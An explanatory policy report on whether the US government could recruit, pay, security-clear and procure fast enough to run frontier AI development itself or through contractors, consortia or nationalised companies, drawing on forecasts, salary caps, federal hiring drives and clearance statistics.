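# Could the US government hire and procure fast enough to run frontier AI development?

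## What a government project would need, and who thinks it could work

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of the most capable AI models. In the United States, a few private companies do this work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, writers with quite different politics have predicted that the federal government will direct this work or take it over, or demanded that it do so, because of the technology's military uses, its dangers or the wealth it brings to a few owners. Whether the government could do this without falling behind depends largely on how fast it can hire people, grant them security clearances and buy what they need.

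### What frontier development consumes

The scarcest input is people. Hallard (2026), who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the knowledge of a handful of particular researchers separates a frontier laboratory from a mid-ranked one. Hallard adds that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. Researchers work in separate specialities, such as model architecture or numerical stability, and one cannot easily replace another. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, traces nearly all the leading research teams to two organisations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

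The laboratories also need chips, land, buildings and electricity on the scale of heavy industry, and Hallard puts their commitments to buy future computing in the billions to tens of billions of dollars. Federal spending on AI research is much smaller. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up research with AI. That money covers 278 projects, at an average of about $18 million each, and the total is less than a single computing contract at the upper end of Hallard's range.

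The work also requires fast decisions on poor evidence. The leaders in the performance rankings change within weeks, sometimes days, and managers commit to expensive training runs based on trend lines and small experiments that may prove unreliable.

A federal agency that tried to do all this itself would face rules that mostly don't apply to private laboratories. It would pay most of its white-collar staff on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, which is capped by law. Critical position pay, a legal authority to exceed the normal limits, covers only a small number of posts. Special hiring authorities let an agency appoint people without the usual competitive process. Anyone who handled classified information would need a security clearance, at a level such as Secret or Top Secret. The agency would buy equipment and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main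 rulebook for federal purchasing, unless it could use an other transaction agreement, a type of contract exempt from most of the ordinary rules. Contractor-run national laboratories have long offered a way around the pay scale, because the government owns the site but a university or company employs the staff.

### Five forms of project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the most exact definition of a government-led project. The government must decide whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. It need not choose the training data or manage the engineers. If a law obliged a company to hand over a copy of any militarily important model, the project would not qualify, because the company would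 have decided whether and when to train it. A presidential power to halt a training run would also not be enough if the government never acquired the model.

IAPS divides such projects into five forms. The right-hand column below follows from its definitions.

| Form | How it works | Who employs the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private, in one centralised project | Their existing employers, unless the laboratories merge into a federal body |
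| Single contractor | One company willingly signs a contract and does the work from beginning to end | The company |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does the work from beginning to end | The government or a laboratory contractor |
| Nationalised company | A company begins the work and a government laboratory finishes it | The company at first, then the government or a laboratory contractor |
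| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the work | The company |

None of the five requires the researchers to join the civil service. IAPS counts a laboratory as governmental if an agency owns most of it, or if officials make up most of its management or board. The Naval Research Laboratory qualifies, and its scientists are federal employees because the Navy both owns and runs it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also qualifies, but its scientists are not federal employees because a private partner operates it for the Energy Department. Nationalisation could likewise mean absorbing a whole company, only the project team, or only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). If the government took only the weights, nobody would change employer, and the government laboratory would have to finish the work with its existing staff.

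To compel companies legally, the government would probably use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry to national priorities. A company that signed a contract willingly would still count as a contractor if it were later forced to put the government's order first.

Every form of government project needs some capable officials, even if all the engineers stay in the private sector, because someone in government has to understand a training run well enough to decide when it should stop.

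### How likely forecasters think each form is

IAPS put the question to 11 people in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Participants first made estimates alone. They then saw one another's figures and reasons, looked at data on 35 past American technologies, and revised their estimates after a discussion.

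Policy experts and forecasters were asked to assume that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States first develops an AI system that makes AI research go ten times faster. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts said 40% and the forecasters 28%. Of the 34 percentage points, 14 went to a consortium, 9 to a single contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to a nationalised company and 3 to legal compulsion. The consortium, the contractor and legal compulsion, which can all leave the researchers on private payrolls, account for 26 of those points.

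Historical data offered some reason for participants to raise their estimates. By IAPS's count, government-led projects accounted for 78% of past American megaprojects and 57% of important technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of notable AI developments. A simple model that weighted all the comparison groups equally gave an estimate of 59%. Most participants raised their estimates only slightly after seeing these data.

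Four participants said that government laboratories lag far behind industry in computing and especially in talent, which could keep them from catching up in time. Four thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could carry out any plan. But one participant pointed out that the government could ban the most advanced research at private companies and then hire the people who lost their jobs. IAPS concludes that a project in the next few years would almost certainly have to rely on private-sector talent, and that the government would have time to build an in-house team only if the project came later.

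The workshop's participants forecast who will build a particular system. The workshop did not measure how fast the government can hire or buy, or ask participants to estimate it. The 4% they gave a government laboratory reflects both doubt that officials would try and doubt that they would succeed, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### The case that the government could not keep up

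The economist Tyler Cowen most flatly denies that a government project could work. In June 2026, after a federal directive cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, he wrote in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* that one constraint on officials' next steps was that the government cannot nationalise the AI companies "and then proceed to run them effectively". He does not argue for this claim, but two other points in the post partly support it. He says that foreigners make up a significant share of the companies' best staff, and that American regulatory institutions are poorly suited to a period of radical innovation.

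Other critics of state control make political objections. Thierer (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, a choice now left to competition. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that legislators would fight over the sites of government data centres. Both objections would apply to almost any state enterprise, whereas Hallard's is specific to AI laboratories. Hallard's is also the fullest version of the argument that Cowen does not make.

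A government project would first need tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Staff learn from training runs that succeed or fail for reasons they only partly understand, and the government could seize chips, code and weights without gaining any of that experience. Researchers in California who have it can move to a rival at will because they are not bound by non-compete agreements, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to resign on principle.

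Hallard then describes a hypothetical confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The government compels the company to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses certain military requests. Staff comply, but they stop working late and start writing paperwork to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign over a month, and their teams have to reorganise around systems that those people understood best. Investors lower their valuation of the company because of the political risk, which puts its computing contracts in doubt. The government provides loan guarantees in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the workforce, because some employees may no longer discuss their work with others. Competitors release better models, customers gradually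 leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Hallard acknowledges that this is a thought experiment, and its conclusion depends on every step in a long argument being right. Its best real evidence is that Meta hired researchers away from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leaders by early 2026. If that is right, a government that matched private pay could fail too.

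In the scenario, coercion starts the decline, and oversight and secrecy prolong it. Nobody joins the federal payroll, so federal hiring doesn't cause the delay. A company that wanted the contract would avoid the coercive opening steps, but probably not the reporting and security clearances. Hallard also concedes that the argument weakens if automated research makes the staff less necessary.

### The case for a merged project

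Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at an AI laboratory, shares the low opinion of government but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *IV. The Project* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

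Those researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner envisions something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government. Such a project would inherit several frontier teams, so it would not have to recruit one. In the IAPS scheme, the project is a consortium, the form that workshop participants thought most likely.

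Aschenbrenner argues that the government moves late and then very fast. His example is March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income within weeks. That shows how quickly Congress can release money in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly agencies can turn the money into a working organisation. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" on AI too. He argues that the state must step in whether or not it is good at this, because no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage effort. He leaves the question of how to make the project effective for others to answer.

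The security that justifies the project might also make it fail. Aschenbrenner wants the core researchers to work in a facility built for classified work, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Hallard expects similar conditions to slow a laboratory down and drive people out. Both think that such researchers care about more than money, but Aschenbrenner trusts that a sense of duty will keep them on the project, whereas Hallard thinks the most committed will leave first.

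### Control without a takeover

A third group of writers doubts that the government will want to own or run AI companies. They use the term "soft nationalization" for gradually adding controls over companies that stay private, such as reporting duties, clearance requirements and board seats. They think a mix of these controls would satisfy most national security concerns at far less cost than taking over businesses tied to some of the world's largest corporations.

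The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) sets out the likely stages of government control. The government first monitors the laboratories through test results and reports on computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to certain training runs and releases. Later it brings companies into classified development and claims priority on their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. In the article's forecast, the laboratories end up much like defence contractors.

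By the IAPS definition, most of this is not a government-led project, because the company still decides when to train. The arrangement is appealing largely because the government would not need to hire a frontier team or buy a frontier cluster. It would need enough experts to review what the companies build at the pace they build it. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to new models before release, through a voluntary 30-day process. Even that wait is not trivial in a field where the lead can change within weeks.

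Some proposals for public ownership would also leave AI development inside the companies. Thierer notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and cites reports of preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about federal stakes. A stake would change who profits and perhaps who sits on the board, but it would not by itself make researchers federal employees on the General Schedule.

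### The case for public employees

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose moving the two companies' staff into government if the companies fail in the financial markets. The government would turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and have public utilities run their data centres. Schneier and Sanders say employees should be paid like civil servants, and those who dislike that can go elsewhere.

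Schneier and Sanders want to pay staff on the civil service scale, which seems likely to cause the mass departure that Hallard describes. But their plan assumes that the AI companies have already collapsed, and they doubt that the remaining private laboratories could still afford much higher salaries. They would also ration training runs according to public cost and benefit, so they would not consider a slower laboratory a failure. This makes their plan hard to compare with Aschenbrenner's, which is meant to win a race. Contractor-run laboratories such as Livermore are the obvious model for their plan, but they do not pay their staff on the civil service scale.

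In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) claim that government staff could be quicker than contractors. They want the government to supplement private industry by building its own data centres, training models on them and hiring AI specialists in significant numbers. They argue that decades of contracting out have left agencies dependent on expensive suppliers and unable to judge what they buy. In-house experts would build systems for public purposes and make the government a better customer. Critics say the government cannot build or hire fast enough. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that it has done so before when the national need was urgent, and that the hiring would be worthwhile in itself because it would rebuild lost capacity.

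Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, disputes nearly all of this from experience in government supercomputing and, more recently, the AI infrastructure business. Sitaraman and Pascal count on "more affordable mission-driven staff"; Lockwood replies that no such people exist in AI, and that specialists the government trained would leave once they learned their market value. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already rely on contractors to deliver the closest thing the country has to public AI infrastructure. Lockwood now works in that industry and so has an interest in the answer, but the example is fair. It shows that the government can field very large computers without building everything itself, though not that the same arrangement could produce a frontier model.

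### Where the positions part

The proposals differ first in how much recruiting they require. Sitaraman and Pascal's plan depends on specialists accepting federal jobs, as does Schneier and Sanders's, though on easier terms. Aschenbrenner and the soft-nationalization writers need specialists only to stay in their current jobs as the government gets more involved. The federal record on pay and hiring therefore matters much more for the plans that rely on public employees than for a consortium, where the danger is that people resign.

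Using contractors would not avoid the need for security clearances, because an engineer at a private contractor needs one to see classified information just as a civil servant does. Proposals differ on how much of the work the government would classify. Aschenbrenner would have the entire core team do classified work, while The Cairo Review foresees secure facilities for selected models. One participant in the IAPS workshop warned that a project under military or intelligence control might shut out foreign nationals, a substantial loss because many of them work at the leading laboratories today.

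Purchasing matters most in the forms of project that avoid federal hiring. A government laboratory has to buy chips and power, but a government that works through a contractor has to buy the whole effort, and work can't start until both parties sign a contract. Sitaraman and Pascal claim that contracting takes considerably longer than in-house development. Lockwood says this is untrue, and neither side gives any timings. Funding could also cause delays. One workshop participant said that a single contractor would need funding from Congress, which can be slow to act, while another thought a consortium might need only coordination and no federal money.

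## Can the government recruit AI researchers?

AI researchers would be on the federal payroll in both Sitaraman and Pascal's public AI programme and Schneier and Sanders's nationalised laboratories. Federal law would limit their earnings to far less than the leading companies pay.

### What agencies may pay

General Schedule pay varies by region but cannot legally exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for the government's most senior appointees. In 2026 that cap is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Scientists in designated senior posts can earn up to $228,000. Bonuses add little because a separate limit covers nearly everything an employee receives in a year. That limit is $253,100 for most staff and $292,300 for some senior ones, according to OPM's director, Scott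 Kupor (Kupor (2025), in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*).

Critical position pay is the main way past these ceilings. OPM can approve it for a post that requires an extremely high level of expertise and matters to an important mission, but only as much as the agency needs to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. Agencies have used it sparingly. OPM loosened the rules in August 2026 (Kupor 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). Agencies can now request up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and Kupor himself can approve higher rates, which previously needed the president's written approval. He lists "advanced research leaders" among the suitable posts and sets no general dollar limit on the higher requests. But the law allows critical pay for no more than 800 posts across the government at any time.

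The highest published figure, $400,000, is for investment programmes related to national security, not AI research. In May 2026 President Trump approved salaries up to that level for as many as 400 posts in those programmes. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* describes the intended recruits as investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who would expand supplies of critical minerals and other strategic materials. These posts count towards the 800, so if agencies fill them all, at most 400 remain for every other purpose. A federal laboratory with 1,000 researchers could not pay them all this way even if no other agency used the authority.

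### The gap with private pay, and what closing it would cost

Anthropic's visa filings show base salaries from $300,000 to $690,000. Employees also receive company shares, which for the most sought-after people are worth much more than their salary. The last column of the table uses an assumed package of $10 million over four years, or $2.5 million a year, a cautious reading of the Meta offers Hallard describes.

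| Federal limit in 2026 | Maximum | $300,000 salary | $690,000 salary | $2.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | 1.5 times the limit | 3.5 times | 12.7 times |
| Senior scientific posts | $228,000 | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 11.0 times |
| Critical position pay, default maximum | $253,100 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 9.9 times |
| Critical position pay, investment posts | $400,000 | 0.75 times | 1.7 times | 6.3 times |

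A government salary of $400,000 would exceed the lowest of Anthropic's filed salaries. But the government still could not offer shares, which account for most of the pay gap for senior researchers.

If Congress removed the pay ceilings, a thousand researchers would cost $690 million a year at $690,000 each, or $2.5 billion at $2.5 million each. The second figure is large for federal AI research, at half of what agencies recently committed to the Genesis Mission. But a frontier laboratory's computing commitments can be several times larger, and a government that could pay for the computing could probably pay for the people. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, November 2025) calls it prohibitively expensive to keep even hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. That is true for an agency with an ordinary budget. For a project on the scale that Aschenbrenner describes,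 pay law would restrict hiring more than the budget would, and Congress could change that law.

Officials have so far made much smaller changes. PolicyRisk's *OPM Tweaks Pay Caps for Top Government Expert Jobs* reports OPM's estimate that paying about 400 people above $253,100 would cost an extra $20 million to $40 million a year. That is about $50,000 to $100,000 per person.

### The AI Talent Surge

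The largest recent test of federal AI recruitment began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden's executive order launched the AI Talent Surge. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), AI applications to the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order. Two of these programmes received more than 2,500 applications in two weeks. From January to March 2024, applications for AI jobs were double those in similar periods in the previous two years.

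By 31 March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly, and the special programmes had added 22. These figures exclude the Defense Department, which had its own plans to hire thousands. By late July the total had passed 200, and Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* reported a target of at least 500 by the end of fiscal 2025, in September 2025. The task force had earlier described the 500 as additional hires, which would have made the total nearer 750. In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) put the number at over 250. If these counts cover the same kinds of job, the surge brought in about 34 people a month in its first five months and about 11 a month in the next seven.

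Many of these people were not AI researchers. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included data scientists, software engineers, economists, sociologists, product managers, civil rights lawyers and recruiters. Some recruits would build and train models, but for agencies' own work. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, wanted 50 technologists for jobs such as making air travel safer and combating child exploitation.

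The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements and found that agencies had met all of them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). OPM had given agencies a direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates, and about 30% of the AI job announcements used it. Even so, agencies told the task force that they needed over 350 more professionals than they planned to hire. The task force conceded that the government cannot match private pay for technical jobs.

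Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (2025) reports, citing former officials, that the new administration quickly pushed out most of the recruits in early 2025. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that a tenth remained. Her estimate is not an official count, but the reason for the losses is well documented. Managers can easily dismiss new federal employees during their probationary period. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) notes that many of the AI recruits were still in that period when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. Others held fixed-term posts or worked in technology offices that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency closed or absorbed.

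Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's AI office under Biden, expects the episode to make specialists more hesitant to work for the government. A researcher choosing between Anthropic and a federal laboratory would now have to consider the chance that the next administration ends the job, as well as the lower salary.

### Tech Force

The Trump administration began its own recruitment drive, Tech Force, in December 2025. It aimed to place 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two-year terms. OPM runs a single application process and passes candidates to the agencies, which was supposed to make hiring quicker.

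Tech Force started slowly. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, and on 17 November Kupor said the number was "just about 500 engineers", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The programme reached half its goal in a little under a year. Nearly all of that progress came after June, at close to 90 people a month, several times the pace of the AI Talent Surge. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme would reach its target.

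Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing candidates on board takes a long time even after Tech Force finds them. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security approval programme for cloud software, wrote in a post that veterans' preference, the advantage federal hiring rules give former service members, had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

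Neither Tech Force nor the AI Talent Surge tested whether the government could recruit frontier researchers. Agencies wanted people to modernise their systems, write policy and apply AI to public services, and Tech Force mainly seeks early-career applicants. No one knows how many of the thousands of applicants had ever worked on a large training run. The two drives show that many technologists will apply for federal jobs at federal pay, and that a central programme can eventually place several hundred in a year. A frontier project would need fewer people than that, but would have to recruit them from a much smaller pool of candidates, all of whom already have better-paid jobs.

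### How long hiring takes

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data that MeriTalk reported in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from the hiring request to the accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day of work. The wait after acceptance explains how Tech Force could have 200 hires when only 10 had started work. OPM has told agencies to get the total below 80 days.

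A single three-month delay would not ruin a project lasting several years. A bigger worry is whether the process picks the right people. The Federation of American Scientists found that in 90% of openly advertised competitions, agencies relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources staff. Neither is likely to identify someone who can diagnose a failing training run. About a quarter of hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities they could use.

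Special hiring authorities do not reliably save time. *Building AI Surge Capacity* examined how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis, and found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. That is no faster than the general average, though the average covers every sort of federal job and these routes are for specialists. The Institute for Law & AI considers three of them the most promising, and each has a drawback:

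- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an outside employer can lend staff and share the cost of their pay, but for-profit companies, including the frontier laboratories, are excluded.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from private companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments, which bypass the usual competition, allow a wider range of work but have no means of sharing the cost of a salary with the old employer.

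Conflict-of-interest rules are a further barrier. Researchers at AI companies often hold stock options or other claims on their employer's shares, and federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect such holdings. Someone who joins for a few months has little reason to sell them. Selling might make sense for a career move, but a researcher who expects the shares to multiply in value would still give up a great deal. Former officials also face restrictions on what they may do after they leave. One set applies to anyone whose basic pay reaches $197,220, according to Kupor's pay memorandum. That threshold is $20 above the General Schedule ceiling, so paying researchers above that ceiling would bring almost all of them under those restrictions. Researchers who need clearances face a further wait.

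In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities for AI specialists. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also gave OPM 120 days to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The institute had recommended a similar reserve. The reserve could help in an emergency, but it would not staff a laboratory because its members would keep their ordinary jobs.

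### Ways around the pay scale

*Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) describes an OPM arrangement, first used in Tech Force, that lets people take leave from a private employer, become full-time federal employees and keep their deferred compensation. For a researcher whose wealth is mostly in unvested shares, this could matter more than any likely rise in federal salaries. But it leaves the researcher with a large stake in a company that the project might buy from, regulate or compete with, which is the kind of conflict that ethics rules exist to prevent. The company also has to agree, and the Institute for Law & AI expects employers to resist lending people when a crisis makes those people especially valuable to them. As of early June 2026, Tech Force had brought in one technologist directly from a partner company.

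Contractor-run laboratories have a much longer record. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal for the Energy Department, has about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 contractor staff, or roughly one for every 30, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes*. An AI project on this model would be outside the General Schedule, so it could pay market salaries if the agency overseeing it agreed to fund them. Lockwood, a former contractor, mentions another advantage, which is that his employer kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget.

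The contractor-run nuclear laboratories show that the government can run very large technical programmes, but not that frontier AI researchers would join one. No private company competes with the government to design nuclear warheads, whereas an AI researcher at a national laboratory could leave for a private one at any time. The Institute for Law & AI describes the government's existing AI security teams, including those at the national laboratories, as typically small and overextended. The officials in charge are also hard to keep because their skills are in demand elsewhere, so a contractor-run project would still face the federal hiring problem on a smaller scale.

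Supporters of public AI also count on a sense of mission to attract researchers. The rush of applications after Biden's order supports this, and Quirarte says engineers like the challenge of working with huge data sets to improve services for millions of people. But frontier researchers may already find their work at private laboratories important, and many believe their employer has a mission too.

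Lockwood thinks the government would need to pay AI researchers more, but that higher pay alone would not be enough to recruit them. He calls pay "an obvious challenge" and points out that competitive salaries would have to exceed the president's, which is $400,000. He also thinks that the government moves at the pace of its slowest thinker because it works by consensus, and that it gives ambitious people little recourse when a poor colleague holds the team back. He argues that specialists will keep leaving until the government offers competitive total pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best performers.

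Lockwood offers no data on why people leave, and says he is not an expert in AI. One of his complaints is also out of date. He wrote in 2024 that the penalty for underperforming in government is a lifelong salary with no critical responsibilities, but within months the government had dismissed many of its newest technologists regardless of how well they worked. His general point still holds, since insecure jobs at low pay are even harder to fill. It applies less to a contractor or a consortium, where researchers could keep their existing managers and ways of working.

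### Whether automated researchers would remove the problem

The commentator Andrew Curran argues that the government may not need any of today's staff, because automated researchers could run the laboratories instead. If so, most of the difficulties above would matter for only a few years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

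On these figures, a government that took over a laboratory today and lost its researchers could not keep it at the frontier. The agents failed at more than half of these half-day tasks, and OpenAI's researchers were there to choose the tasks, notice the failures and finish the work. Deciding which large training run to pay for is harder than any of these tasks. But Curran's claim is about the future, and the success rate doubled in seven months. If that trend continues, a project that starts in 2028 might need only a few dozen people who can direct and check the agents, and the government could give that many people critical position pay under existing law.

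Those few dozen would be among the hardest people to recruit, because every laboratory would want them for the same purpose. The agents would also be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is close to the top of Anthropic's filed salaries. Pay ceilings would not apply to that spending, but the government would have to buy the agents and the computing to run them, most likely from the companies that employ the researchers it could not hire.

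## How long security clearances take and whom they exclude

Contractors' staff are outside the federal pay scale, but for classified work they go through the same background checks and face the same citizenship rule as civil servants.

### From application to access

An agency or a cleared company has to sponsor a person for a clearance, usually after making a job offer. In the first stage, initiation, the applicant completes a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which performs about 95% of federal background investigations, then checks records and sources. In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh what the investigators found and decide whether the applicant is eligible.

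Some work requires more than a Top Secret clearance. Access to sensitive compartmented information, which includes much intelligence material, needs separate approval, and some agencies also require a polygraph or psychological examination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average and that an existing clearance may not speed it up. The Institute for Law & AI gives a range of six months to over a year for Top Secret with compartmented access.

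Cleared researchers also need an approved place to work. In March 2026, contractors' representatives complained that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organisation, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). A project that needed a new secure building might therefore wait longer for the building's accreditation than for its staff's clearances. DCSA approves contractors' classified computer systems much faster, in 64 days on average.

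### Why the published times disagree

Officials publish several figures for how long clearances take. Some cover only the investigation, while others cover the whole process. For two decades agencies reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases, a method Congress established in 2004. They did not begin counting every case until 2026. Government-wide averages also include a very large number of military recruits, which makes them a poor guide for contractors.

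The government-wide figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks the current reform of federal vetting. The contractor figures are DCSA's, as reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs in *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and a later article.

| What the figure covers | Whose cases | Which cases | Period | Top Secret level | Secret level |
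|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | All DCSA cases | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |
| Investigation only | All DCSA cases | All | April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| End-to-end | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| End-to-end | Defence contractors | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| End-to-end | Defence contractors | All | Latest 2026 figures | 243 days | 197 days |

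Top Secret cases take 67 days by the measure an official might cite and 243 days by the one a contractor might cite, and both figures are accurate. The contractor's figure is the better guide for a consortium or a single-company project because it includes every stage and the slowest cases.

### Clearing several hundred researchers

The 243 days consist of 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. If a project began all its applications on 1 January, the average decision would come around 1 September, and many would come later. ClearanceJobs notes that foreign involvement, money problems, criminal conduct or substance abuse can make a case take much longer than average. AI researchers often have foreign relatives and collaborators, so they may well take longer to clear than the typical defence contractor. If a project depends on a handful of people, one slow case among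 them could matter more than the average processing time.

The number of applicants is not the main difficulty. Five hundred applications would add about 0.4% to the 121,000 investigations DCSA had pending in mid-2026. Energy Department contractors, including national laboratory staff, received 2,741 initial Top Secret decisions in the last three months of 2025. But small groups can still face delays. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had about as many prospective hires waiting for clearance as there would be people in the core team Aschenbrenner envisions.

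Hiring more investigators would have a limited effect. Halving the investigation time would cut the average wait for contractors from 243 days to about 195, and eliminating it would still leave 146 days, nearly all of them for adjudication. Speeding up adjudication would require more adjudicators, or rules that let officials decide simple cases faster.

Faster investigations can lengthen the queue for adjudication. In March 2026, a DCSA adviser told the industry committee that clearing the investigation backlog had sent a large number of cases to adjudicators, according to ISOO's minutes. About 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases were awaiting adjudication. DCSA responded by trying to close the straightforward ones quickly.

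### Recent progress and unreliable records

Investigations have become much faster. The average time for the fastest 90% of Top Secret-level cases fell from 157 days in July–September 2025 to 67 days in April–June 2026. It was briefly lower, at 57 days, at the end of March, and the Performance Accountability Council called investigation speeds that quarter the fastest in over a decade. DCSA's pending cases fell from 259,000 in late 2024 to about 101,000 in March 2026.

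The backlog then grew again. The council's main report puts it at 121,000 cases for the following quarter, while the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts it at more than 152,000. Both attribute the rise partly to alerts from continuous vetting, the automated checks on people who already hold clearances. The main report warns that the larger backlog could slow investigations again.

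DCSA hopes that AI will save more time. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using AI for many very small decisions and then passing the result to a person. Particular checks may now take hours instead of months, but the average Top Secret-level investigation still took 82 days that quarter.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found missed goals at nearly every stage. Czyz (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The average was 127 days in late 2022. The Defense Department planned to finish a new computer system for vetting in 2019 and now expects to finish it in 2027. Partly because of that delay, the council has postponed completion of the whole reform from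 2026 to 2028.

The older figures are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared seven agencies' case records with the statistics used to oversee them, and found that 63% of 305 statistics were inaccurate or incomplete. It found errors in 86% of the timeliness data, and a third of the wrong figures were off by at least 20%. Most of these errors came from a calculation method that did not follow official guidance, so much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

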